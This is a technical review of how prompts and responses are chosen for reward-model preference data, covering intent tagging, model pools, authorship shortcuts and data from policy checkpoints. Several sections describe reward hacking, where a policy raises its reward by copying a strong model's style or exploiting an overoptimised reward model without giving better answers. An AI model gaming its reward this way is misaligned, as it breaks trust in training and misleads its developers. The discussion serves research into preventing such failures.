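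Finding enough rare prompts also requires a large log. If an intent makes up 0.5% of requests, a developer needs a log of about 8,000 requests to find 40 examples. Some intents are much rarer. *ProAgentBench* (2026) breaks down 7,222 real uses of language models. Looking up information and answering knowledge questions account for over 55% of them, while mathematical calculation appears 29 times and error correction once. At that rate, collecting 40 requests for error correction would take nearly 290,000 uses, so a developer would do better to write the prompts.

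Another problem with even sampling is that the results depend on how the intents are divided. Splitting coding into ten intents would raise its allocation from 100 pairs to about 690, even though what users want hasn't changed.

### Thousands of tags

A list of 20 intents is too coarse to reveal many gaps in prompt coverage. In *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built a much finer list by asking ChatGPT to tag the intentions behind each query in a collection of public instruction datasets. ChatGPT had no fixed list to choose from, and it produced over 100,000 different tags.

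Many of these were variants of each other, so the researchers cleaned them up. They dropped every tag that appeared fewer than 20 times, which left 8,541. Standardising capitals, punctuation and word endings merged tags such as "Information Retrieval" and "information_retrieval" and left 7,157. They then converted each tag into a vector representing its meaning and clustered the vectors, which merged tags such as "request for more information" and "information request" and left 6,587. Finally, they used 1,772 rules to merge tags that almost always appeared together, such as "mathematics" and "math problem".

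GPT-4 judged the tags to be correct in 96.1% of the cases it checked, and their meanings to be consistent across queries in 86.6%. Human annotators found no errors, but they checked only 40 cases. The frequency filter is a bigger concern for anyone looking for gaps in coverage, because it removed over 90% of the tags. Many of those were surely noise, but the filter would also have removed any intent that was rare in those datasets.

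Lu and colleagues define a dataset's diversity as the fraction of all tags that appear in it, and its complexity as the average number of tags per prompt. A tag counts even if only one prompt has it, so a dataset could have a diversity of 100% and still be overwhelmingly about coding.

Requiring a minimum number of prompts for each tag is impractical when there are so many tags. Prompts in Lu and colleagues' pool averaged about 4.5 tags, so giving every tag 40 prompts would take at least 59,000 prompts. They instead sorted the prompts from most tags to fewest and went down the list, keeping each one that added a tag not yet covered. At the end of the list, they cleared the record of covered tags and started again, repeating this until they had enough prompts. This method covers all the tags with few prompts but favours complicated requests. The 6,000 prompts they selected averaged 16.6 tags.

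A 13-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the responses to these queries scored 6.44 on MT-Bench, a test of chat ability, slightly above the 6.39 of a similar model trained on 125,000 examples. But the selection raised complexity as well as diversity. When the researchers held complexity and dataset size fixed, scores rose with tag coverage but were roughly flat between 50% and 90%. A random sample from the pool covered 71.9% of the tags and scored about as well as a sample selected for 70% coverage, so careful selection may add little when the source is already broad. These experiments trained models by imitation, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models.

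In the first Qwen report, Bai and colleagues used about 6,600 tags and a sampling algorithm that balanced diversity and complexity to choose prompts for the reward model's human preference data. They published no comparison with and without balancing, so readers outside the company can't tell how much the balancing helped.

They did report the reward model's accuracy before and after training on the new labels. The model had already been trained on a much larger set of lower-quality comparisons. Accuracy rose from 62.7% to 74.8% on one test set of Qwen's own responses and from 61.6% to 69.7% on another. It fell from 76.5% to 74.0% on a test set from Anthropic and changed by less than a point on four other outside sets. The new data therefore improved accuracy on similar data, as better coverage would, but not in general. The new annotators and responses may explain the gain as well as the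 prompts do.

### The UltraFeedback subsets

The best-known attempt to compare the benefits of using varied prompts and using better models to generate responses is *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers split up UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 rated many models' responses to prompts from several sources. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on each subset and averaged its results over six categories of benchmark. Before this training, the model averaged 56.8.

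| Training data | Preference pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from strong models | 10,000 | 57.3 |
| Responses from middling models | 10,000 | 58.1 |
| Responses from weak models | 10,000 | 57.5 |
| TruthfulQA prompts | 811 | 56.7 |
| FalseQA prompts | 2,339 | 57.8 |
| UltraChat prompts | 9,929 | 58.6 |
| Evol-Instruct prompts | 10,000 | 58.1 |
| ShareGPT prompts | 19,948 | 57.9 |
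| Flan V2 prompts | 20,939 | 58.9 |
| Full dataset | 60,908 | 61.0 |

The full dataset's score of 61.0 is the one the researchers report elsewhere for direct preference optimisation, so the subset study used that method and trained no reward model. Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model reached 62.2 on the same data.

Ivison and colleagues concluded that the choice of prompts matters, while the strength of the models that generate the responses makes relatively little difference. Their averages provide little support for ranking prompts above response strength, because the prompt sources differ greatly in size. Scores span 2.2 points across prompt sources and 0.8 across strength groups, but the lowest-scoring prompt source has 811 pairs and the highest-scoring has nearly 21,000. Without the two small sources, the prompt span shrinks to 1.0 point. UltraChat and Evol-Instruct,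 which have about as many pairs as the strength groups, differ by only 0.5. Size doesn't explain every gap, since ShareGPT scored below UltraChat despite having twice as many pairs. Some gaps may also be noise, because the researchers give one score per subset with no error bars.

The comparison between strength groups also doesn't show whether it matters that responses come from a variety of models. The experiment varied the quality of the responses, but every group mixed several models. The strong group, for example, included GPT-4, WizardLM-70B and Google's Bard.

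The full dataset beat the best single source by 2.1 points, but it has almost three times as many pairs, so the gain may come from its size rather than from mixing prompts. The fairest comparison available uses the strength groups, whose 10,000 prompts presumably came from all the sources. They averaged 57.3 to 58.1, no better than the two single sources of that size, which averaged 58.1 and 58.6. This isn't strong evidence against mixing, though, because limiting each pair to responses of similar strength may have lowered the mixed groups' scores.

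Scores in the separate categories are better evidence for using a broad mix of prompts. ShareGPT prompts, taken from conversations that ChatGPT users shared, gave the best instruction following of any single source but lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 87.5. FalseQA gave the best safety score, Flan V2 the best truthfulness and UltraChat the best reasoning. TruthfulQA prompts led in no category, contrary to the paper's claim that every source was best at something. They also produced the lowest truthfulness score, although truthfulness was tested on TruthfulQA itself.

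Ivison and colleagues also varied the unlabelled prompts used to train a policy with reinforcement learning. Adding prompts that resembled the test improved maths performance but had little or no effect on overall performance. For a narrow goal, matching the prompts to the intended use helped more than varying them.

### Chat logs, public datasets and synthetic prompts

Chat logs contain real requests, but each log represents only the people who used one service. WildChat's users got free access to OpenAI's models through Hugging Face, a site popular with machine-learning developers, in return for sharing their conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson compared the mix of intents in WildChat with that in randomly sampled conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Text generation rose from 6% to 12% of Copilot conversations over six months of 2024, and from 23% to 55% of WildChat conversations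 over the period they studied. Sampling prompts in proportion to WildChat's final mix would give text generation nearly five times its final share in Copilot.

They also found that WildChat's mix most resembled that of Copilot's heaviest users. A chatbot attached to a search engine probably attracts people who want to look something up, so Copilot isn't a neutral standard. About half of its conversations were simple factual lookups even at the end of the period. The comparison is still good evidence that no single log can represent users in general.

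Other logs have other biases. *ShareChat* (2025) collected conversations that users had chosen to make public, which may be the ones that went unusually well or badly. About 102,000 of its 142,000 conversations came from ChatGPT and fewer than 1,000 from Claude. Nearly 95% of WildChat's users have only one conversation in the log, according to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), so WildChat contains little evidence of what people ask after months of use.

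AI companies have much larger records but publish only summaries, which outsiders can't check. *We still don't know how people are really using AI* (Guo) describes an academic response, the AI Observatory, which pooled 24,521 conversations from about 5,000 users across seven existing datasets. The conversations end in 2025. A developer with a product already in use should prefer its own recent log, with users' consent, to any of these sources.

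The logs contain many languages that prompt sets often leave out. WildChat and the dataset *Search Arena* (2025) each include over 70. But Ivison and colleagues discarded every prompt tagged as multilingual when they collected extra prompts from WildChat and another log, and Lu and colleagues warn that their findings, mainly from English, may not apply to other languages. A prompt set can look well balanced across intents and still be entirely in English. Adding languages quickly reduces the number of prompts available for each combination of intent and language. With 20 intents in ten languages, there are 200 combinations, so 2,000 prompts would provide only ten for each.

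New features also change what users ask. Prompts in Search Arena, whose chatbots can search the web, average about a tenth the length of those in WildChat. A log from before a product gained web search would be a poor guide to the prompts it receives afterwards.

Long tasks are even harder to cover. *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a dataset of conversations from recruited participants, has a median of eight turns per conversation, compared with two in WildChat and in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another widely used log. Its creators argue that real use is shifting towards long sessions of coding, research and planning. Preference datasets often leave such conversations out because, when a user talks to two models at once, the conversations diverge after the first turn and the label then applies to two different exchanges. Ivison and colleagues removed all multi-turn conversations from their Chatbot Arena data for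 this reason.

A set of opening requests lacks the context that builds up during a conversation, even if it covers every user intent. One solution is to take a conversation partway through, treat everything so far as the prompt, and compare two possible next responses. For an agent fixing a bug in a large program, the prompt would include the files it has read and the output of its tools.

Public instruction datasets are easy to obtain, but their creators often select for difficulty or polish. Most of the prompts that Djuhera and colleagues examined were of medium or high difficulty. In three of the four general datasets, over 75% of prompts were rated good or excellent. In HelpSteer, the exception, 35% were rated average or worse, often because the request was unclear or lacked context. Removing such prompts is a common way to improve a dataset, and Djuhera and colleagues did so for their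 own mixture. But real users often write unclear requests, and a reward model trained without them can't learn whether a good response should guess what the user meant or ask for clarification.

A language model can write prompts to fill a gap in minutes, but these synthetic prompts tend to differ from real ones. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares synthetic and real questions for a system that answers from a collection of documents. The synthetic questions were spread evenly across the whole collection, which made them more diverse but less like actual use. Real users wrote short queries, often a single phrase, about a few urgent matters such as exam deadlines. A system that always returned the same five popular pages scored 0.545 on the real questions and 0.233 on the synthetic ones.

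Models asked to imitate users still behave differently from real users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) scores simulated users with a divergence measure that is lower when behaviour is more realistic. On coding tasks, real users scored 0.32, while nine untrained simulators, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.63 to 0.68. Results for writing were similar. Synthetic prompts are therefore best kept for intents that are too rare to collect, and should follow the length and style of real requests.

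### Measuring variety and fit

Different measures of prompt diversity can rank the same datasets differently, and some are poor predictors of which data helps. In *From Macro to Micro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) built training sets of equal size from 117,000 instructions. They varied diversity in three ways, by the number of topic clusters, the number of intent tags like InsTag's, and the number of distinct words or word pieces. They then trained language models on the sets by imitation. A score of 50 meant a model was as good as one trained on 10,000 random examples.

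With 10,000 examples, going from the least to the most diverse set raised the fitted score by 2.4 points for clusters and 4.9 for tags. Increasing the variety of words in the instructions lowered it by 5.5 points, so varied wording is no substitute for varied intents. With 30,000 examples, the gain from tags shrank to 2.1 points, so breadth may matter most when the dataset is small. The same language model wrote the training responses and judged the results, which makes the exact sizes of these effects less reliable.

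Counting intents, clusters or tags leaves out how evenly the prompts are spread among them. Entropy includes this:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the fraction of prompts with intent i, and e^H can be read as the effective number of intents. In the earlier example with 20 intents, proportional sampling gives 4.2, the floor 9.6 and even sampling 20. To measure coverage, we can instead calculate the KL divergence from users' requests to the prompt set:

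D = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

where qᵢ is the fraction of requests with intent i. This is 0 for proportional sampling, 0.18 nats for the floor and 1.55 for even sampling. Entropy favours even sampling and KL divergence favours proportional sampling, but neither favours the floor, which had the lowest average error. A developer who simply maximised diversity or minimised the mismatch with the log would miss the best of the three plans.

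Niu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tags to Trees*, combined the two aims in one selection rule. They considered earlier tags too coarse to separate topics such as matrix decomposition and linear equations, so they extracted finer tags and arranged them in a tree, with broad subjects above specific concepts. Their rule scores each new example by how much information it adds to the tree, giving less credit as concepts repeat, and can subtract a penalty for KL divergence from a chosen target distribution. Adding the penalty improved results in the target subjects by an average of 4.24% over selecting for quality and breadth alone. This is evidence for favouring coverage over diversity when the target is known, though it again comes from imitation training.

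Prompt sets with the same mix of intents can still differ greatly. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained classifiers to identify which dataset a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. They then took three well-known datasets and, for each pair, selected subsets with the same mix of tasks, topics, follow-up requests and lengths. Accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 points, to between 75% and 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

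Selecting subsets with similar classifier scores worked better than matching by category. It also removed most of the differences in categories, without using any category labels. For one pair of datasets, the gap in the mix of tasks fell from 13.1 points to 1.6, close to the 1.3 expected between random halves of a single dataset.

A developer could use the same method to check a preference dataset, by training a classifier to distinguish its prompts from recent user requests. If the classifier can do this easily, the prompts differ from real use in some way that the intent labels don't capture. HH-RLHF, a preference dataset that Anthropic collected from paid crowdworkers, was the easiest to recognise of the seven datasets that Suh and Chang compared, with 86% of its conversations identified correctly. Some of the differences a classifier detects may not harm a reward model. Suh and Chang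 found that models trained on one dataset and tested on another did worse when the two datasets were easier to tell apart, but those models simulated users and did not score responses.

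## Sampling responses from several model families

Preference training compares at least two responses to each prompt. The simplest way to get them is to sample one model twice, but then the reward model isn't trained on mistakes that only other models make. Developers therefore often keep a fixed list of models, called a pool, and pick a few to answer each prompt.

UltraFeedback, the dataset whose subsets Ivison and colleagues compared, is the best-known example. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built it from a pool of 17 models, including GPT-4, Google's Bard and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. For each of about 64,000 prompts, they picked four models at random and collected one response from each. GPT-4 then scored each set of four responses together, which yielded about 340,000 preference pairs in total.

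The pool is less varied than its size implies. Ten of the 17 models are versions of Llama, including several that other groups made by training it further. If OpenAI's two models count as one family and the remaining five as one each, there are seven families. The entropy formula used earlier for the effective number of intents gives only 4.0 effective families. Two models drawn at random are both versions of Llama a third of the time.

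Some of this repetition was deliberate. Cui and colleagues worried that a reward model would learn to associate a style of writing with quality, so they included models from the same series that differed in size and training. Llama 2, for example, appears with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so responses in much the same style can be good or bad, and style predicts the label less well. They also told each model to follow a randomly chosen principle about helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty or following instructions, so that it would behave differently on different prompts.

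A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained only on UltraFeedback matched human labels on 66.8% of pairs, averaged over four outside test sets. The best other open reward model with results on all four had 7 billion parameters and averaged 60.1%. This is decent evidence that the dataset as a whole works, but not that its pool of response models is the reason, because the two reward models also differed in size and in many other aspects of their training data. Another open reward model, which Cui and colleagues tested on three of the sets, outperformed the UltraFeedback model on two of them.

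### Size, temperature and family

A developer can vary the responses by changing the model's size, family or temperature. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word. A temperature of T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If two possible next words have probabilities of 80% and 20%, the more likely one stays at 80% at a temperature of 1, but rises to 88% at 0.7 and 99.6% at 0.25.

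Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) combine all three in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*. They collected five responses to each of 4,000 UltraFeedback prompts from four models, using one model at two temperatures, and scored them with an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The table gives the results for the 3,854 prompts that had all five responses.

| Response model | Temperature | Average score | Ranked first | Ranked last |
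|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.25 | 18.7 | 31.8% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.7 | 17.6 | 22.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 17.3 | 28.2% | 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.0 | 16.7 | 16.2% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.8 | 4.0 | 1.7% | 79.8% |

Model size made by far the biggest difference, but only at the bottom of the size range. The smallest model scored nearly 13 points below the next worst, while the 14-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family by about one point, and the larger model's lower temperature may account for some of that. Raising the 7-billion-parameter model's temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 lowered its score by less than a point.

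Llama 8B and Qwen 7B were sampled at the same temperature and had nearly the same average score, but Llama ranked both first and last more often. The two families seem to be good at different prompts. This makes pairs of their responses especially useful, because a reward model can't predict the winner just by learning that one family is better. The pattern may partly reflect the judge, though, since Skywork-Reward-V2 is built on Llama 3.1 8B.

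Haldar and colleagues wanted rankings with obvious gaps between the responses, so they discarded any prompt on which two neighbouring responses scored within half a point of each other. This left 2,279 prompts. The filter suited their purpose of training policies directly on the rankings, but it would be less suitable for training a reward model. A policy's responses to one prompt are often close in quality, and a reward model trained only on obvious gaps has no examples of such close comparisons in its training data.

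### Different models, similar answers

Using several models does not guarantee the contrasts within pairs that a reward model needs. Suppose responses vary in caution with variance σ². If two responses to the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, their expected squared difference in caution is

E[(c₁ − c₂)²] = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

When rewards are a weighted sum of features and the two scores are fairly close, the information a pair provides about caution is roughly proportional to the expected squared difference in caution between its two responses. This equals 2σ²(1 − ρ), where σ² is the variance of caution across responses and ρ is the correlation in caution between the two responses. Independent responses give 2σ². If ρ is 0.8, because nearly every model hedges on the same medical questions and is blunt about the same recipes, the figure is 0.4σ². The developer would then need five pairs to learn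 as much about caution as from one pair of independent responses, and adding a model with the same habits would not change that.

High correlations are plausible even between different companies' models, because developers train on much of the same web text and often on the outputs of each other's models. A developer can counter this by requesting one cautious answer and one blunt one, or by having the second model read the first response and try a different approach. This makes the correlation negative, and at ρ = −0.5 the expected squared difference rises to 3σ². UltraFeedback's random principles can bring the correlation down towards zero but not below it, because they are drawn independently.

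When a developer asks for contrasting responses, the results may not resemble anything a policy would produce. The developer also has to know which differences to ask for, since responses that differ in caution won't help correct a reward model that misjudges arithmetic.

### Four tests of a 17-model pool

In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how well reward models trained on responses from UltraFeedback's pool of models judge responses from other models. They relabelled the dataset with ArmoRM, an existing reward model that served as the gold standard. Their training set had 51,200 rows, each with a prompt and two of its four responses.

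Hong and colleagues then tested the reward models on four sets of responses. One contained the two unused responses to each training prompt, so both the prompts and the response models were familiar. Another contained the familiar models' responses to new prompts. For the other two sets, four models outside the pool (Gemma 2 2B, OLMo 2 7B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Mistral 7B) answered either the training prompts or the new ones. The researchers avoided Llama and Qwen models here because the reward models were built on those families and Llama dominates the pool.

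Where a prompt had four responses, they measured agreement with the gold model by Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four responses make six pairs. If the reward model and the gold model order one pair differently, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, which the table uses to put all four tests on one scale.

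| Reward model | Same prompts, same models | New prompts | New response models | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 81.3% | 80.8% | 75.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 84.2% | 84.2% | 78.0% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.8% | 84.0% | 81.0% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 85.0% | 85.3% | 79.6% | 79.4% |

The reward models scored less than a point lower on new prompts, but about four to six points lower on responses from new models. For the larger Qwen reward model, τ was 0.705 on new prompts, 0.592 on responses from new models and 0.587 when both were new. Hong and colleagues conclude that using diverse models in preference data is crucial.

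This comparison does not establish that variety matters more in responses than in prompts, because the response models changed much more than the prompts did. The new prompts were a random sample from the same sources as the training prompts, so they contained the same kinds of request. The new response models came from different families and were mostly newer. A fair comparison would also hold out whole categories of prompt, such as all coding prompts.

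Some of the loss may also occur because the new responses are harder for any reward model to rank, rather than because they are unfamiliar. UltraFeedback's pool ranges from a weak early model, Alpaca 7B, to GPT-4, so many of its pairs have an obvious winner. The four new models all have between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, so their responses are probably closer in quality. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train another reward model on the new models' responses and see how much better it does on the same test.

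A pool of 17 models didn't prevent the loss, even if unfamiliarity explains all of it. Hong and colleagues never varied the number of models, so their results don't show whether 5 would have done worse or 50 better. The results are still another reason to distrust held-out pairs, since a policy in training is, in effect, another model outside the pool.

They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy against the larger Qwen reward model. The proxy reward rose throughout training, but the gold reward stalled in the second half. The pool of 17 models was therefore not enough to prevent overoptimisation, and we can't tell whether the pool delayed it without a run on a narrower one.

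A change to the loss had a larger effect. Hong and colleagues argue that the Bradley–Terry loss lets some responses get extreme scores, so they added a penalty equal to the square of the average score in each training batch, multiplied by a small weight. With the resulting reward model, the gold reward kept rising during policy training, even though the reward models with and without the penalty had learned from the same prompts and responses. The penalty also raised agreement on the hardest test from 79.4% to 80.5%, but agreement on new prompts with familiar models rose to 86.0%, so the gap caused by the new models hardly narrowed.

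### Pretraining a reward model to tell models apart

In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a far larger pool for a different purpose. Their method, POLAR, first trains a reward model to recognise whether two responses came from the same model. This needs no preference labels, so they could train on trillions of tokens of text.

For each example, they took the opening of a document and picked two models at random. One model wrote two continuations, A₁ and A₂, and the other wrote one, B. The reward model then learned to score A₂ above B when it had A₁ for reference:

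loss = −log σ(r(x, A₁, A₂) − r(x, A₁, B))

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with authorship in place of a preference. The pool had 53 models fresh from pretraining, 53 chat models and 78 intermediate checkpoints of a single model. The 106 pretrained and chat models are less varied than they look, since most belong to seven series and 22 of the 53 pretrained ones are versions of Qwen. Dou and colleagues chose a sampling temperature of 1.0 because low temperatures gave too little contrast between the continuations and high ones distorted the models' usual behaviour.

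The second stage trained the reward model on about 150,000 prompts, each with three responses that people had ranked. The model learned to score the second-best response above the worst, using the best as a reference. The finished model therefore needs a good reference response to the same prompt to score a response, and it gives higher scores to responses that resemble the reference in the ways people care about.

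One of their examples shows what "resemble" means in practice. The prompt is how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", and the reference gives the correct answer, three, in one short sentence. A reworded correct answer scored −1.3, a correct answer that first listed the letters scored −6.5, and a wrong answer in almost the same words as the reference scored −9.5. Both correct answers scored higher than the wrong one, but the one that listed the letters scored about five points below the other because it was written less like the reference.

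POLAR did well at predicting human preferences. On RMB, a benchmark for reward models, the 1.8-billion-parameter version correctly chose between the second- and third-ranked responses 74.0% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model. POLAR led by 25 percentage points on science and technology questions (79.8% to 54.8%), while the Skywork model was slightly better on harmlessness. The comparison somewhat favours POLAR, because it was designed to use the top-ranked response as a reference and the Skywork model was not. When Dou and colleagues gave the Skywork model the reference too, it became less accurate on average.

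After pretraining alone, POLAR scored only 66.3%, about the same as a method that used a standard text-embedding model to measure how similar each response was to the reference. Knowing which model wrote a response is evidently not enough to predict whether people will like it.

The policy experiments are more relevant to reward hacking. Dou and colleagues trained InternLM3, an 8-billion-parameter policy, against several reward models and averaged its results over 20 benchmarks. Its average before this training was 56.5.

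| Reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| With reference responses, no pretraining | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| POLAR, with references and pretraining | 62.6 | 63.2 |

Pretraining added 3.2 points for the smaller reward model and 2.4 for the larger one. Without it, the reward models were still competitive at predicting preferences, so a developer who tested only that would have missed much of the benefit. POLAR also worked well with other policies. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 47.4 to 56.3, while a 72-billion-parameter reward model without this kind of pretraining raised it to 49.6.

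These results are good evidence for POLAR but weaker evidence for using large pools of models. The ablations remove the pretraining or the references but never change the number of models that wrote the text. Pretraining the larger version took 912 GPUs for 175 hours, and some of its benefit may come from the extra training on text of any kind. Repeating the pretraining with the same number of tokens from only ten models would test whether the larger pool matters. Dou and colleagues also measured final benchmark scores, not how gold reward changed as the policy moved away from its starting point, so the gains don't necessarily mean POLAR is harder to exploit.

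### When the author predicts the label

POLAR shows that a reward model can learn to recognise which model wrote a response. In ordinary preference training, this ability is a shortcut because strong models usually beat weak ones. A reward model can therefore predict many labels from the style of the model that wrote the response, without judging its quality.

Suppose a strong model wins 80% of its comparisons with a weak one. A reward model that detects only which model wrote a response minimises the Bradley–Terry loss by scoring the strong model's responses log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points, above the weak model's. It will then rank 80% of held-out pairs correctly. That accuracy looks good, but the reward model does no better than chance when both responses come from the same model.

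Policy training depends on comparisons between responses from the same model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's report on a family of reasoning models, describes a typical procedure. The policy writes eight responses to each prompt, and the reward for each response depends on how far its score is above or below the average of the eight, so a bonus that all eight receive for sounding like the strong model cancels out.

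But if some of the eight sound more like the strong model than others, the bonus doesn't cancel, and training pushes the policy towards the strong model's mannerisms. The policy can then gain up to 1.39 points without improving its answers, so a dataset deliberately made diverse would have caused reward hacking. With the penalty of λ = 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, a gain of that size would offset the penalty on up to 28 nats of KL divergence.

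The gain from this shortcut depends on the models in the pool. In Haldar and colleagues' data, the smallest model had an average rank of 4.64 out of 5, so it lost about 91% of its comparisons. Four of the ten pairs for each prompt include it. A reward model that always preferred the other response in those four pairs, and guessed on the other six, would get about 66% of all pairs right. Llama 8B and Qwen 7B scored about the same on average, so recognising them is little help in predicting which response is better. A pool of equally capable models from different families should therefore make the shortcut less useful than a pool that ranges from very weak to very strong.

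UltraFeedback mixes model sizes within a series, which weakens the link between a family's style and quality but can't remove the shortcut. A 70-billion-parameter model may be recognisable among smaller versions of itself, for example by its vocabulary. Because four different models answer each prompt, no pair in the dataset requires the reward model to rank two responses from the same model.

Some experimental evidence also supports the case against mixing. *More is Less* (2025), a study of safety training with direct preference optimisation, found that models trained on pairs of their own responses were consistently better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) than models trained on pairs that included responses from people or other models. Safety was especially poor when the preferred responses came directly from a stronger model. When pairs set an outside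 response against one of the model's own, the training loss fell quickly but safety did not improve to match. *More is Less* suggests that this happened because the model learned to recognise the source of each response.

This finding may not carry over to reward models, for two reasons. First, a model's own responses are on-policy data, meaning that they resemble what it currently writes, and this may have helped regardless of any shortcut. Second, the study used direct preference optimisation. Razin and colleagues found that its implicit rewards are less robust to rewordings, so they may depend more on surface features. The harm was also mostly confined to safety, and the methods differed little on general tasks. A developer might reasonably mix families for most prompts and treat safety prompts separately.

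### Bad responses from the stronger model

Wang and colleagues tried to break the link between a model's strength and the preference label by including some pairs in which the preferred response came from a weaker model, DeepSeek-V3, and the rejected one from its stronger successor, DeepSeek-V3-0324. A reward model that simply favours the stronger model's writing gets all of these pairs wrong.

It is hard to get a strong model to write a bad response that isn't obviously bad. Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each prompt so that it was slightly off-topic, then had the stronger model answer the new version. If the original prompt asked how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, for instance, the rewritten one might ask about a cotton shirt. The stronger model's answer would be fluent and perhaps entirely correct, but to the wrong question. They also tried asking strong models directly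 for subtly wrong answers, but this didn't work.

If authorship were the only problem, the number of reversed pairs a dataset needs would be easy to calculate. Suppose a strong model wins 80 of 100 ordinary pairs. Adding 60 reversed pairs, which it loses, brings it to 80 wins and 80 losses, and the best score gap based on authorship alone falls from 1.39 to zero. Adding 100 instead would bring it to 80 wins and 120 losses, and the reward model could then lower its training loss by penalising the strong model's style by 0.41 points.

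NVIDIA's full dataset had 82,000 pairs, of which about 46,000 came from two public datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, so at most about 36,000 were generated. Wang and colleagues report no comparison with and without the generated pairs, so the benefit is unknown. The finished reward model, with 72 billion parameters, scored 95.2% on the benchmark RewardBench, but much of its strength may come from its size. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 92.0%, and the researchers found that smaller reward models gave more weight to style and less to overall quality.

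The method also relies on a narrow kind of bad response, the off-topic answer. These answers usefully teach a reward model to check whether a response addresses the prompt, but they don't teach it to detect a faulty step in an argument that stays on topic. If nearly all of the strong model's rejected responses are off-topic, the reward model could learn to prefer the strong model's style whenever the response is relevant. Both response models in these pairs are versions of DeepSeek-V3, so reversing which one is preferred does little to stop a reward model from favouring one family over another.

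A simpler remedy is to include pairs in which one model wrote both responses, so that recognising the author doesn't help. These pairs also resemble the comparisons the reward model will make during policy training. However, two responses from one model tend to be similar, so each label provides less information. Using both kinds of pair avoids relying on either. With four responses per prompt, as in UltraFeedback, two models from different families can each answer twice, which gives two pairs with a single author and four with different authors.

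## Adding responses from successive checkpoints

A developer chooses a pool of response models before training begins, but the policy changes during training and can end up writing responses unlike any from those models. The developer can therefore save checkpoints of the policy, collect labels on their responses and add the new pairs to the reward model's training data.

### How a policy leaves its reward model's data behind

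Suppose a reward model's scores for the starting policy's responses are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Fully optimising the policy reweights these responses by exp(r/λ), which moves the mean score to 1/λ and leaves the spread unchanged. With λ = 0.25, the mean becomes 4, at a KL divergence of only 8 nats. Half of the trained policy's responses score above 4, compared with one in 32,000 of the starting policy's. A dataset of 10,000 pairs from the starting policy has 20,000 responses, so it will probably contain at most one that scores above 4.

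Stopping partway to collect labels makes these responses much easier to find. At λ = 0.5, the mean score is 2 and 2.3% of responses score above 4, so 10,000 pairs from this checkpoint would contain about 450 such responses. Getting that many from the starting policy would take about 7 million pairs.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) showed that even unlimited data from the starting policy may not be enough. A reward model usually can't represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the responses in the data, which is generally not the best one for a later policy's responses. In the example above, responses that score above 4 contribute so little to the training loss that misjudging them barely increases it.

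Recent reward models still have this problem. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter policy trained against a fixed judge, a language model that reasons in writing before giving its verdict. The policy's gold rating peaked at 803 on the Elo scale, which converts win rates into points, and fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo formula, the later policy would win about 15% of comparisons with the earlier one. A policy trained against the same kind of judge, but one that had no preference training, was at 542 by then. A policy trained against a judge that had preference training but answered without reasoning peaked higher, at 961.

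### The loop in practice

The usual remedy is to repeat the whole pipeline by sampling responses from the latest checkpoint, having people label them, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the paper behind Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, is an early and influential account of this approach. The researchers had found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of data there. So they had crowdworkers chat with the best available policies and compare their responses. They then mixed these comparisons with the old ones and trained new reward models and policies.

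The researchers updated the deployed policies roughly once a week for about five weeks and collected 22,000 helpfulness comparisons from them. They already had 44,000 from the starting model and 52,000 from best-of-N sampling, usually with N = 16. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses more alike. The researchers worried that the new data would therefore lack variety, so they often deployed several checkpoints at once.

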